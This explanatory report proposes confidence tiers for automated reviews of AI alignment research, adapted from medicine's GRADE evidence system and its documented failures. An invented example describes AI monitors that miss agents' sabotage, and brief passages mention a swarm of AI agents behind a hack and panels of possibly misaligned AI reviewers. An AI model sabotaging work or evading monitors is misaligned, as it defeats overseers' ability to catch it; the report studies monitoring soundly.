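# Grading how far automated reviews of AI alignment research can be relied on

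## What is being graded, and the four levels of checking

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they don't. Much of it is experimental. For example, researchers train a model to be less deceptive and measure the change, or build a monitor that watches an AI agent for signs of sabotage. Other work is mathematical or philosophical. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes between designing and running experiments, conceptual work on what the field should aim for and how to measure it, and direct work to make a particular system better aligned. Cotton-Barratt considers experiments the most obvious fit for current AI agents. Designing the measurements is often the hardest part of an experimental project, and it has more in common with the conceptual work.

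AI agents already do some of the experimental part of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents devise training methods to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers.

AI is also used in peer review, in which experts examine a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new venue for the field, surveyed the available tools in April 2026. Some are little more than checklists. Springer Nature, for example, ran a program over nearly half a million manuscripts in 2025 to look for problems such as missing ethics declarations. But the founders also listed a dozen services that write whole reviews, and they knew of no independent party that had systematically compared these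 services with each other or with human reviewers. An automated reviewer is an AI system that examines a paper and reports on whether its claims hold, and the question here is how far that report can be relied on.

### Trust in a verdict, strength of evidence, usefulness

Grading a review means stating how far a reader can trust its verdict on a claim, which is different from grading the paper. Suppose a paper rests a broad claim on twelve test prompts, and a reviewer who has repeated the whole experiment concludes that twelve prompts are too few. The paper's evidence is poor, but the verdict is very trustworthy. Now suppose a model reads only the abstract of a careful paper with ten thousand tests and gives the verdict "supported". The evidence is good and the verdict happens to be right, but the review gives a reader almost no reason to trust it.

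Usefulness is a separate matter. The Alignment Journal plans to publish each accepted paper with a short text by a reviewer, which the founders first called a "reviewer abstract". The reviewer gives caveats, relates the paper to earlier work and identifies who is likely to benefit from reading it, so that potential readers can decide whether to read on. This text can help them even if the reviewer never checked the main theorem. The AAAI-26 conference gave every full submission an AI review, and 53.9% of survey respondents judged the reviews useful, according to the Alignment Journal's summary. Like other satisfaction surveys, this one doesn't measure how many of the individual criticisms were correct.

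A less obvious substitution is to score automated reviewers by what journals later do. *Preprints.ai* describes a service that compares its AI agents' scores with publication records and gives more weight to agents whose past scores were closer to those records. If the agents gave a preprint a 2 for novelty and it then appeared in a tier-5 journal, the gap counts against them. This should make the agents better at predicting editors' decisions. But editors choose papers for novelty and importance as well as truth, so an agent could do well on this measure and still be poor at catching false claims.

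### One claim, checked four ways

In an invented example, researchers test three monitors, which are AI models that read the transcript of an agent's work and raise an alarm if the agent is attempting sabotage. All 1,000 transcripts in the test contain sabotage, and each monitor misses 100 of them, or 10%. The researchers state in their paper's abstract that a majority vote of the three misses only 2.8%. This statement is a claim, meaning something a reviewer can check separately from the rest of the paper. The check level is the kind of check the reviewer completes on the claim, and there are four levels.

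Textual review means judging the claim from the paper and the literature alone. A majority vote fails when at least two of the three monitors miss the same transcript. If each misses 10% and their misses are independent, the probability of that is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The number fits, but a careful reviewer would also ask whether the misses are independent, since three models with similar training may well be fooled by the same tricks. The reviewer can't settle this from the paper's text unless it reports how often the monitors missed the same transcripts.

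In an audit, the reviewer inspects the code, data, logs and transcripts behind the claim without producing new results. Here the reviewer opens the analysis script and finds that it never counts a vote. The script calculates the 2.8% from the three miss rates using the formula above, though the paper presents the figure as a measurement. The logs also show that all three monitors repeatedly miss the same transcripts.

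Recomputation means producing the result again, which a reviewer can do in two ways. The reviewer can rerun the paper's code, which will print 2.8% again because the formula is in the code. Or the reviewer can rebuild the experiment, run the three monitors afresh and count the votes. If 70 of the 1,000 transcripts now get past at least two monitors, the true figure is about 7%, two and a half times the figure in the abstract. Because "reproduced" could describe either procedure, a review that uses the word needs to state which one the reviewer carried out.

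A formal proof is written in a language, such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. The reviewer could prove that if three events are independent and each has probability 0.1, then at least two of them occur with probability exactly 0.028. The proof would put that statement beyond doubt, but the statement doesn't apply to these three monitors, because their misses are not independent. Writing "machine-checked" beside the abstract's sentence would mislead anyone who thought the proof covered the monitors.

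In the example, looking at the script exposed an error that a rerun would have repeated, so the order of the levels is only a rough guide to their strength. The sentence from the abstract also depends on both a piece of arithmetic that is true and a claim about three particular monitors that is false. A single grade for the sentence would be wrong about one of them, and a single grade for the whole paper would be even less accurate.

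### Verdicts, tiers and error rates

A verdict is the reviewer's conclusion about one claim. "Supported" means that the claim passed the check, and "flawed" means that the reviewer found a definite error. "Questioned" means that the reviewer raised a doubt but could not settle it. "Unverified" means that the reviewer could not check the claim at all, perhaps because the data is not public.

The confidence tier is a label for how far a reader can rely on that verdict. It starts from the check level and then moves up or down for stated reasons. The formal proof in the example would start a "supported" verdict at a very high tier, but the tier would have to fall steeply once somebody noticed that the proof and the claim were about different things. The tier applies to the verdict rather than the claim, so a "flawed" verdict at a high tier means that the reader can rely heavily on the finding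 that the claim is flawed.

How reliable a kind of check is depends on how often it errs, and it can err in more than one direction. Imagine 100 claims, of which 80 are sound and 20 are faulty, and an automated reviewer that returns these verdicts:

| Verdict | Sound claims | Faulty claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 60 | 6 | 66 |
| Flawed | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Questioned or unverified | 15 | 4 | 19 |
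| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The false support rate is the share of faulty claims that the reviewer labels as supported, which here is 6 of 20, or 30%. Coverage is the share of sound claims that the reviewer labels as supported, which is 60 of 80, or 75%. Neither figure means much alone, because a reviewer can get a perfect score on either one without being useful. A reviewer that labeled every claim as supported would have 100% coverage but also a 100% false support rate, and one that always answered "unverified" would have a 0% false support rate but also 0% coverage.

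Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer finds. With one error per faulty claim, that is 10 of 20, or 50%. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, which is 10 of 15, or about 67%. Both figures assume that the reviewer identified the right error in each of the ten cases, since a strict count would not credit calling a faulty claim flawed for a bad reason. Recall and the false support rate don't add up to 100% because the reviewer left four of the faulty claims questioned or unverified. Those four are a much smaller problem than the six it marked as supported, because readers won't think that an "unverified" claim passed.

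In the table, 6 of the 66 claims marked "supported" are faulty, so a "supported" verdict has about a 9% chance of being wrong, even though the false support rate is 30%. That chance would be higher if more of the 100 claims had been faulty to begin with.

Filling in such a table for a real reviewer requires knowing beforehand which claims are faulty, usually by planting the errors. A reviewer can be too harsh and still miss many errors. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) found that four AI models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of already published articles, yet caught only 17.0% to 60.5% of planted flaws, depending on the model.

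### Two journals at the end of 2026

These error rates are relevant to decisions that editors will soon make. The Alignment Journal will let authors and reviewers use AI as they like, provided they remain responsible for what they submit. The machine learning conference ICML was stricter in 2026. It ran two tracks, one that banned language models and one that allowed them for comprehension and polishing but not for judging the paper.

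The Alignment Journal's April plans give AI two jobs in checking papers. One is at desk review, when an editor decides whether to send a submission to reviewers. A tool would look for problems that an editor can confirm from a quoted paragraph or two, such as factual errors, mathematical mistakes and unreliable inferences. In the terms above, this is textual review. At first only the editor would see the result. Later, if the tool proves accurate, it might return a flagged paper to its authors before any editor has looked at it, with an invitation to resubmit. The founders write that this is justified only if the flagged problems are "consistently real, significant, and the authors' responsibility". Much of that condition concerns precision. With the reviewer in the table, a third of the complaints sent back to authors would concern errors that don't exist.

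The other job is to supply a full report from a commercial service. The Alignment Journal's founders consider Refine the most notable such service and put its price at $30 to $50 a paper, compared with the roughly $3,000 a paper they thought reasonable for human reviewers. The human reviewers would see the AI report only after filing their own. The founders accept that this may waste some time, but they prefer it to having reviewers anchor on one report. The rule also has a statistical benefit, because two reviewers who agree after reading the same AI report have not given two independent opinions.

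It will be hard to measure at the journal itself whether any of this works. The journal gets few enough submissions for editors to audit the tools by hand, but the founders concede that this is also too few for statistical power. Checks from other fields may not help much either, since alignment research has few settled methodological conventions and a checklist for clinical trials would transfer badly.

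The journal is very new. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that it was open for submissions. That day, its homepage listed four papers under review and none as published. One of the four is about when a panel of possibly misaligned AI reviewers can safely approve an agent's actions.

*Mirror* goes much further, with language models doing all the research and writing. It covers interpretability, the branch of alignment research that tries to explain a model's behavior by what happens inside it. Its publisher, the Machine Institute, explains in a description reprinted in The Living Library's *Mirror* that the journal is for both human and AI readers, and that its findings should become training data for future automated research systems. The publisher therefore welcomes even incremental and confirmatory papers, which a person would not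 have time for. This makes reliable checking more pressing, because an error in such a paper could pass into later systems without a human having read the paper. The Alignment Journal's founders mentioned *Mirror* in a note to their April post and wondered whether others got value from it. It is unclear how *Mirror* has fared since.

The need extends beyond journals. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (fragments of words) long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the transcripts and still doubted whether the AI's account was true.

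There appears to be no adopted standard for grading reviews of alignment papers. Under the Alignment Journal's acceptance criteria, from September 2026, claims must be "worthy of belief" and results that are hard to reproduce count as less credible, but the criteria include no scale for how thoroughly a reviewer has checked a claim. In July 2026, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues were still calling, in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, for the interpretability field to develop guidelines for auditing its research. The four check levels and the tiers that start from them are therefore a proposal, based on what is known about how each kind of check fails.

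## How medicine grades evidence

The idea of setting a tier by the kind of check and then adjusting it for stated reasons comes from medicine. Doctors and health agencies have had formal scales for grading evidence since 1979, and GRADE, the main one today, works this way.

### From ranking study designs to rating outcomes

The first evidence scale that a doctor today would recognize came from the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination, which was deciding what to include in a routine checkup. According to Blunt's *The Pyramid Schema*, the task force reserved level I for randomized controlled trials, which assign treatment at random. Levels II-1 and II-2 covered observational studies, in which researchers compare people who happened to get the treatment with people who didn't, or compare different times or places. Level III was for opinion, clinical experience, descriptive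 studies and the verdicts of expert committees.

Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine published its own Levels of Evidence in 1998, and many other bodies did the same. Blunt found 195 distinct hierarchies in a systematic review completed in 2020, and most of those later than the Canadian one vary or expand on it. Textbooks often draw these rankings as a pyramid, which comes from an online course for medical students in Brooklyn. Martin Mellish, who designed the pyramid, told Blunt that drawing it in Paint took 20 minutes and that nobody intended the course as a theoretically defensible framework.

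A bare ranking of designs is quick to use, but it gives the same grade to a trial that lost track of half its patients and one that followed them all. It also gives a single grade to a study that may have measured some outcomes well and others badly. In an unblinded trial, for example, doctors and patients know who is getting the drug, which can easily affect how much pain patients report but doesn't affect the count of deaths. The trial could therefore be good evidence about survival but poor evidence about pain. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the risk of bias can differ between outcomes in the same study.

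GRADE stands for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, the group began informally in 2000 with people who wanted to fix the shortcomings of existing scales, and one of its aims was to end the confusion of having so many. Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues presented the system in the BMJ in 2008 and in more detail in a series that opened with *GRADE guidelines 1* (2011). The process they describe starts with an explicit question and a list of all the important outcomes before any grading. More than 120 organizations now use or endorse GRADE.

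GRADE rates the certainty of the whole body of evidence on one outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* uses an older style of definition, in which "high" means that the true effect lies close to the estimate and "very low" means that it is probably very different. *GRADE Certainty Ratings*, by Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, gives the working group's 2017 definition, in which the rating expresses how certain it is that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. This is closer to judging a claim, because a statement such as "the drug prevents at least ten deaths per thousand patients" is either true or false.

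The GRADE guidance had spread across so many articles that some GRADE methodologists wrote a simplified version, Core GRADE, which the BMJ published in seven parts between April and June 2025. The GRADE working group has not formally endorsed it. According to Cochrane (2025), an international network that produces systematic reviews of medical research, the group's official source is the GRADE Book, whose new edition makes major changes built around decision thresholds.

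### The question and the starting level

A GRADE assessment starts with a question that specifies the patients, the treatment, what the treatment is compared with, and the outcome used to judge it (*Core GRADE 1*, Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025). The assessors also choose a threshold, and a different threshold can change the grade even when the data stay the same.

*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia. The pooled trials showed 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (the range in which the true effect plausibly lies) from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The entire interval supports the claims that the drugs prevent some deaths and that they prevent at least 5 per 1,000. But part of the interval is below 10 per 1,000, so the certainty is lower for the claim that they prevent at least 10.

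Once the question is fixed, the study design sets the starting grade. Randomized trials start at high and observational studies start at low, because observational studies are open to confounding. This happens when some other difference between the groups produces the result. For example, several studies once found that people who drank more coffee got pancreatic cancer more often. The real cause was smoking, and smokers drank more coffee. If researchers could have randomly assigned people to drink coffee or not, each group would have had about the same proportion of smokers.

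One exception is a study that had no comparison group. It followed more than 97,000 people for 30 days after a colonoscopy and found 1.64 cases of bleeding and 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000. These events rarely happen in a given month to people who haven't had the procedure, so Guyatt and colleagues consider the estimate as free of bias as one from a rigorous randomized trial.

### Five reasons to rate down

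Assessors then look for reasons to lower the level, which GRADE calls rating down. The first is risk of bias, meaning that the studies lacked safeguards such as blinding. A missing safeguard doesn't always distort the result, so when there are enough well-protected trials, assessors compare them with the rest. In one review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1 day in the three trials at low risk of bias and by 4.4 days in the six at high risk. The reviewers used only the three low-risk trials and did not rate down. If the two sets had agreed, the reviewers could have used all nine trials, again without rating down. But in a review of ways to get young children to eat vegetables, ten of the 15 trials were at high risk and carried 69% of the statistical weight. Those reviewers used all the trials and rated the evidence down.

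Inconsistency is unexplained disagreement between studies, and an average can hide it. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) compares two hypothetical sets of four trials using relative risk, which is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it. In one set, the relative risks run from 0.71 to 0.76. In the other, the treatment more than halves the risk in two trials (0.44 and 0.45) and increases it in the other two (1.17 and 1.25). The pooled results are nearly identical, at 0.73 and 0.74. The second set still deserves a lower grade, unless a difference between the patients or treatments that the reviewers had predicted credibly explains the split.

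Here too the grade depends on the claim. Thirteen studies measured how much a local painkiller, injected during knee replacement, reduced pain afterward. Their estimates of the benefit varied widely, but 12 of them found at least some. The variation is therefore no reason to rate down the claim that the injection reduces pain. It does matter for the claim that the injection reduces pain by at least 10 points on a 100-point scale, because five of the 13 studies found less than that.

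Indirectness is a mismatch between the evidence and the question. In 2020 and 2021, randomized trials showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19. Then the omicron variant took over, and the antibodies neutralized it much less well in the laboratory. The trials were as sound as before, but Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) report in *Core GRADE 5* that a World Health Organization panel now considered them very indirect evidence, because their patients had been infected with earlier variants.

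A common form of indirectness is the surrogate outcome, which researchers measure in place of an outcome patients care about. In advanced kidney disease, disturbed calcium and phosphate levels can lead to fractures. A trial that measures only calcium and phosphate is very indirect evidence about fractures, and Guyatt and colleagues would lower its rating by two levels. Bone density may predict fractures better, so the rating of a trial that measures it might drop only one level.

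Imprecision means the confidence interval is too wide to settle the question. In a review of patients with vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, a reduced dose of corticosteroids led to 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 than the standard dose, but the interval ran from 60 fewer deaths to 36 more. Because this range includes both an important benefit and an important harm, Guyatt and colleagues lower the rating by two levels, so imprecision alone takes randomized trials from high to low.

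The last reason is publication bias, which occurs when studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. One investigation covered 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Of the other 36, which it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A reader of the journals alone would have seen 48 positive results out of 51, or 94%, when the true share across all 74 trials was about half. Usually nobody has the full list of trials and the assessors have to guess, so Core GRADE allows only two descriptions of publication bias, "undetected" and "strongly suspected".

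Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), a set of training slides, explains that a serious concern lowers the certainty rating by one level and a very serious concern lowers it by two. Minor concerns of different kinds can together lower it by one level. The lowest possible rating is "very low".

### Reasons to rate up

Evidence from well-conducted observational studies can also rise from its low starting level, and one reason to raise it is a large effect. Modeling suggests that confounding is unlikely to account for a relative risk above 2 or below 0.5, so Guyatt and colleagues would consider adding one level for an effect of that size, and two if the relative risk is above 5 or below 0.2. For example, observational studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. That would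 justify raising the evidence from low to moderate.

Another reason to rate evidence up is a dose-response gradient, in which more of the treatment brings more of the effect. In studies of radiotherapy after prostate surgery, each additional unit of radiation went with a 2% increase in survival without relapse. But pancreatic cancer also showed a gradient with coffee drinking, because heavier smokers drank more coffee. Assessors who suspect similar confounding should not rate the evidence up.

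The working group's third reason for rating up is confounding that works against the effect. Suppose doctors give a new drug mainly to their sickest patients, and these patients still survive more often than healthier ones who didn't get it. The difference in health can't explain the result, since it should have made the drug look worse. If anything, the true benefit is larger than the studies show. Core GRADE omits this reason, but its approach to rating down includes a similar argument. In unblinded trials of the malaria drug primaquine, doctors knew who was taking it and would have been inclined to blame it for more side effects. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so the lack of blinding was no reason to rate that finding down.

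### One rating from start to finish

Nortriptyline is an antidepressant that researchers have tested as an aid to quitting smoking. *Core GRADE 5* describes a trial in which 901 smokers received either nortriptyline or a placebo, in addition to nicotine replacement. After a year, 11% of the nortriptyline group had quit, compared with 9% of the placebo group. A systematic review that included further trials found a relative chance of quitting of 1.29, with a confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.72. If 90 in 1,000 smokers would quit without the drug, that means about 26 more quitters per 1,000, with a plausible range from 3 fewer to 65 more.

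The question is whether nortriptyline helps people who actually take it. The evidence comes from randomized trials, so it starts at high. The published rating includes no deductions for risk of bias, inconsistency or publication bias. It drops one level, to moderate, for indirectness, because only 59% of the nortriptyline group in the 901-person trial were taking their pills four weeks after the quit date, and the other trials also had problems with adherence. It drops another level, to low, for imprecision, because the interval includes 1, which would mean that the drug makes no difference.

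GRADE has standard wording for each level of certainty. The evidence on nortriptyline is low-certainty, so the drug "may increase" quitting smoking. The wording would be "likely increases" at moderate certainty and "increases" at high certainty.

A health service might instead ask what happens if it offers nortriptyline to smokers who will take it as irregularly as the people in the trials did. The trials are arguably direct evidence for that question, so the rating would drop only one level, for imprecision, to moderate.

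Assessors record the rating for each outcome in a summary of findings table, along with the effect size and the reasons for each change of level. If they need one overall rating, they usually take the lowest among the outcomes critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*. For example, if the evidence on a treatment is high-certainty for survival but low-certainty for a critical side effect, the overall rating would be low.

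### Certainty is separate from advice

GRADE rates recommendations on a different scale, as either strong or conditional. In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) call for a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. The considerations include the certainty of the evidence and the sizes of the benefits, harms and burdens.

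The two scales often agree, but not always. The panel had no trials of the covid-19 antibodies against omicron, yet it made a strong recommendation against the drugs because they were very unlikely to work. The opposite can happen with colonoscopy screening. In a randomized trial with more than 84,000 participants, an invitation to screening prevented about 2 cases of colorectal cancer per 1,000 people over ten years. Someone could fully accept this figure and still decide that the benefit isn't worth the trouble.

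### From grading studies to grading checks

Much of this procedure carries over to automated reviews, although the confidence tier grades a check on a study, while GRADE grades the studies themselves. The closest equivalent in medicine would be grading the people who do GRADE assessments. There is some reason to do that, since studies have found that reviewers often disagree with each other when using RoB 2, a Cochrane tool for judging bias in trials.

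The counterparts in the table are proposals reasoned from GRADE.

| GRADE step | Counterpart in grading a review | Where the analogy is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Frame the question and outcome | State one claim exactly, including any threshold | The authors have already worded the claim, perhaps too vaguely to check |
| Start from the study design | Start from the check level | The check levels are only roughly in order of strength |
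| Risk of bias | The reviewer lacked a safeguard, for example because the same model wrote the paper | Reviewing has no settled list of safeguards comparable to randomization and blinding |
| Inconsistency | Repeated reviews of the claim reach different verdicts | Agreement may mean little, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes |
| Indirectness | The check doesn't quite match the claim | There can be two gaps: between the check and the experiment, and between the experiment and real-world safety |
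| Imprecision | The reviewer ran too few tests to settle the claim | A textual review or a formal proof has no confidence interval |
| Publication bias | The review leaves out checks that failed | Complete logs could show what is missing, whereas medical assessors often have to guess |
| Rate up | The review includes evidence that a faulty check could hardly produce, such as a counterexample that anyone can run | A dose-response gradient has no obvious counterpart |
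| State the level and the reasons | State the verdict, the tier and the reasons | A high GRADE level supports a finding about a treatment, but a high tier can belong to a verdict of "flawed" |

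## Where medical grading has failed

Researchers have tested how well medical grading works, and many of the results are discouraging. Most of the problems they found could easily recur in grading automated reviews.

### Raters disagree

Two people who apply the same tool to the same trial should reach the same judgment. Researchers often measure this with kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters independently use RoB 2 to judge one outcome in each of 70 randomized trials. Kappa for the overall judgment was 0.16. The raters agreed best on whether the randomization was sound (0.45) and hardly better than chance on whether departures from the assigned treatment had biased the result (0.04). They had substantial experience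 with systematic reviews but often knew too little about the subject of the trials.

RoB 2 was meant to improve on an earlier tool. *RoB 2*, the 2019 paper that introduced it, acknowledges that studies had found only moderate reliability for judgments made with the earlier tool.

Better instructions seem to help. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022), four raters assessed 16 trials of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. In a practice round on five trials, their kappa was −0.15, which is worse than chance. The team spent about 40 hours practising and writing instructions for applying each of the tool's questions to this disease and treatment. With the instructions, kappa was only 0.11 on the first five trials but 0.42 on the other 11. The average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. Some of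 the gain may have come from practice, since no comparison group went without the instructions.

GRADE's defenders have reported somewhat better reliability. In a 2013 study, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues had 15 members of the GRADE Working Group and ten students rate the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale similar to kappa, the reliability of two raters rose from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members and from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students. GRADE is therefore much more consistent than intuition, at least among people who have just trained in it.

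RoB 2 is meant for judging one outcome at a time, but Minozzi (2022) found that many systematic reviews gave a single rating to the whole study. Graders of automated reviews might similarly give one tier to a whole paper. They would need written rules with worked examples for each common kind of alignment paper. Two graders should also test the rules independently on a sample of claims before anyone relies on the tiers, because otherwise a tier may depend mostly on who assigned it.

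### Grades predict poorly which results will last

A high grade is supposed to mean that new studies are unlikely to change the result much. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) tested this in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*. They took 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had graded as high, each with more than eight randomized trials, and made 160 snapshots of the evidence at earlier points, such as when only the first four or six trials existed. Thirteen professional reviewers graded the snapshots, two to each, without knowing the final results. The reliability of their grades was 0.56, lower than in Mustafa's study. A snapshot counted as stable if the final estimate was similar in size and its statistical significance had not changed.

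Experts in an earlier survey had expected at least 86% of high-grade results to remain stable, but Gartlehner and colleagues found that 71% to 76% did, depending on how strictly they defined stability. The experts had also expected at most 33% of results with the lowest grade to remain stable, but 54% did even by the strictest definition. Only the moderate grade matched expectations. If someone picked one stable and one unstable result at random and guessed that the one with the better grade was stable, tossing a coin if the grades were equal, they would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for pure guessing.

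This result is weaker than it looks in two ways. Only 17 snapshots received a high grade, so if three more of them had proved stable, the strictest figure would have risen from 71% to 88%. Also, every snapshot came from evidence that eventually earned a high grade. The sample therefore left out questions where the early evidence was poor and later trials overturned it, which is where a low grade is most useful. This probably made the low grades look too pessimistic. It doesn't explain the high grades' failures, because high grades should have done especially well in such a sample.

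Later work is somewhat more favourable to GRADE. Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence*, compared 207 Cochrane reviews with their updates. Evidence in the bottom two grades had about twice the odds of moving to the top two as evidence in the top two had of moving to the bottom two, and no high or moderate evidence fell to very low. However, the estimated effects barely changed on average, whether the grade had gone up or down. Djulbegovic and colleagues suspect that GRADE adds together problems that push an estimate in opposite directions, so two equally accurate estimates can get very different grades. Only 16 of the analyses had been downgraded, too few to rule out a real difference.

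*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, by Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, gives its main finding in its title and adds that evidence of moderate or lower certainty "may be equally prone to being unstable". If so, the top grade is informative but the distinctions below it may not be.

Part of the problem in the 2015 study was the numbers people attached to the grades. When Gartlehner's team used expectations closer to what they had observed (86% for high, 71% for moderate, 60% for low and 33% for the lowest grade), the fit was satisfactory under two of the three definitions of stability. A confidence tier could have the same problem, so its probability should come from counting how often verdicts at that tier turn out to be right. Otherwise, readers will guess a number from the label's wording.

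### Summary scores mislead

Before GRADE, reviewers often scored each trial by adding up points for features such as randomization and blinding. In *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis* (1999), Jüni, Witschi, Bloch and Egger showed how much could depend on the choice of scale. They used 25 published scales to score 17 trials that compared a newer form of the blood thinner heparin with the standard form for preventing clots after surgery.

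On six of the scales, the newer drug had no clear advantage in the high-scoring trials but did better in the low-scoring ones. On seven others the reverse was true, and on the remaining 12 the two groups of trials gave similar results. A reviewer who trusted only high-scoring trials could therefore have concluded either that the newer drug was better or that it had no clear advantage, depending on the scale.

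One individual safeguard did seem to matter. When the people checking for clots knew which drug each patient had taken, trials exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by an average of 35%, though the confidence interval was wide, from 1% to 57%. A total score can easily hide such a problem, because points gained elsewhere can make up for the points lost.

Scores can be useful. A year earlier, Moher and colleagues had applied one short scale to trials from 11 meta-analyses and found that low-scoring trials exaggerated benefits by about a third. But a relationship that holds on average across many treatments may not hold for the one under review. Cochrane now discourages such scores.

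An automated reviewer could repeat the mistake by giving a paper 87 out of 100 for rigor. The paper in the earlier example of the three monitors could earn most of its points for public code, a large test set and clear writing, even though its central number was calculated from a formula rather than by counting votes. A grade should therefore include a description of the problem that matters to the claim, and good marks for unrelated features should not offset that problem.

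### Graders trust the report

Most of these tools assess whether a trial's design was sound, on the assumption that the trial happened as described. John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, looked into how often that assumption fails. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers all 526 randomized trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. For 373 of them, Carlisle had only the manuscript and other public information, such as the trial's registration. For the other 153, he also had a spreadsheet of each patient's measurements.

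Carlisle found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44%), but in only 6 of the 373 without (2%). "False" covered duplicated data, impossible values and incorrect calculations, whether or not anyone had meant to deceive. He called trials "zombies" if he thought they were so bad that a journal would have had to retract them, and found 40 among those with spreadsheets and three among the rest.

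The difference between checking a trial's manuscript and checking its spreadsheet of patient data is the closest parallel in medicine to the difference between textual review and audit. A typical manuscript gave averages for about five patient characteristics at the start of the trial, while a typical spreadsheet had more than 4,500 cells. Carlisle colored the cells by value, searched for repeated sequences and recalculated the averages. He could rarely tell whether a single number was false, but he could see patterns that real patients were very unlikely to produce.

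One of the zombie trials had gone through five revisions and been published before Carlisle analyzed its spreadsheet of 536 rows and 91 columns. When he sorted the rows by age, height and weight, he saw that somebody had copied whole segments of data. In another case, the authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up.

The manuscript alone was sometimes enough to identify a zombie trial. Of the three zombie trials without a spreadsheet, one reported 32 rates, and the number of patients behind each was even. Another reported 23 p values, 21 of them wrong. The third contained data and graphs copied from a published paper.

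The comparison of 44% with 2% isn't entirely fair, because at first Carlisle asked for spreadsheets only when a trial looked suspicious. In early 2019 the journal began requesting them routinely from the countries that submitted the most manuscripts. The table below, calculated from Carlisle's figures, separates the two periods.

| Period | Information available | Trials | Trials with false data found |
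|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | No spreadsheet | 298 | 4 (1%) |
| Before the change | Spreadsheet | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| After the change | No spreadsheet | 75 | 2 (3%) |
| After the change | Spreadsheet | 137 | 59 (43%) |

The gap was still very large after the change, when requests for spreadsheets depended much less on suspicion. A better comparison includes all submissions, with or without spreadsheets. Carlisle found false data in 12 of 314 trials (4%) before the change and in 61 of 212 (29%) after it. A different mix of countries can't explain the whole increase, since the figures for mainland China also rose, from 4 of 47 to 23 of 49. Unless authors suddenly began to submit far more false data in 2019, most of the increase came from looking at the spreadsheets.

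The study still has serious limits. Carlisle alone decided what counted as false, and he knew who the authors were. He wonders whether earlier bad experiences made him more suspicious of submissions from China and Egypt. The true number of trials with false data is unknown, so neither 2% nor 44% is an error rate. He also noticed problems in some spreadsheets only on a second or third look, so an audit can wrongly clear a trial too.

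Reading published figures can uncover fraud when there are many papers to compare. In 2012 Carlisle showed that the patient groups in one researcher's trials were very unlikely to have come from proper randomization. The investigation that followed led to 172 retractions, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*. A similar test is much weaker when applied to a single trial. It gave unremarkable results for 61 of the 73 submissions to *Anaesthesia* that contained false data.

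A clean result on such a test is also easy to overinterpret. *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs* examined published trials of spine treatments and concluded that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* replied that published figures can reveal errors and improbable patterns but can't establish whether fraud occurred.

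Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, asked whether a careful reader could have identified the worst trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* another way. They examined 209 of the trials, including 35 that Carlisle had marked as fit for retraction. Those 35 had somewhat fewer authors. All of them took place at a single center, but so did nearly all the other trials. The journal had patient data for all 35, but this is partly circular, because they had usually been identified from that data.

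Bramley and colleagues also applied RoB 2 to these 35 trials and to 27 others with less serious problems. The tool rated 12 of the 35 worst trials as at high risk of bias (34%), compared with 12 of the 27 milder cases (44%). It gave two of the 35 its best rating. The numbers are too small to show that the worst trials tend to get better ratings, but RoB 2 clearly didn't distinguish them from the milder cases. It can miss a fabricated trial because the trial's report can describe perfect randomization and blinding.

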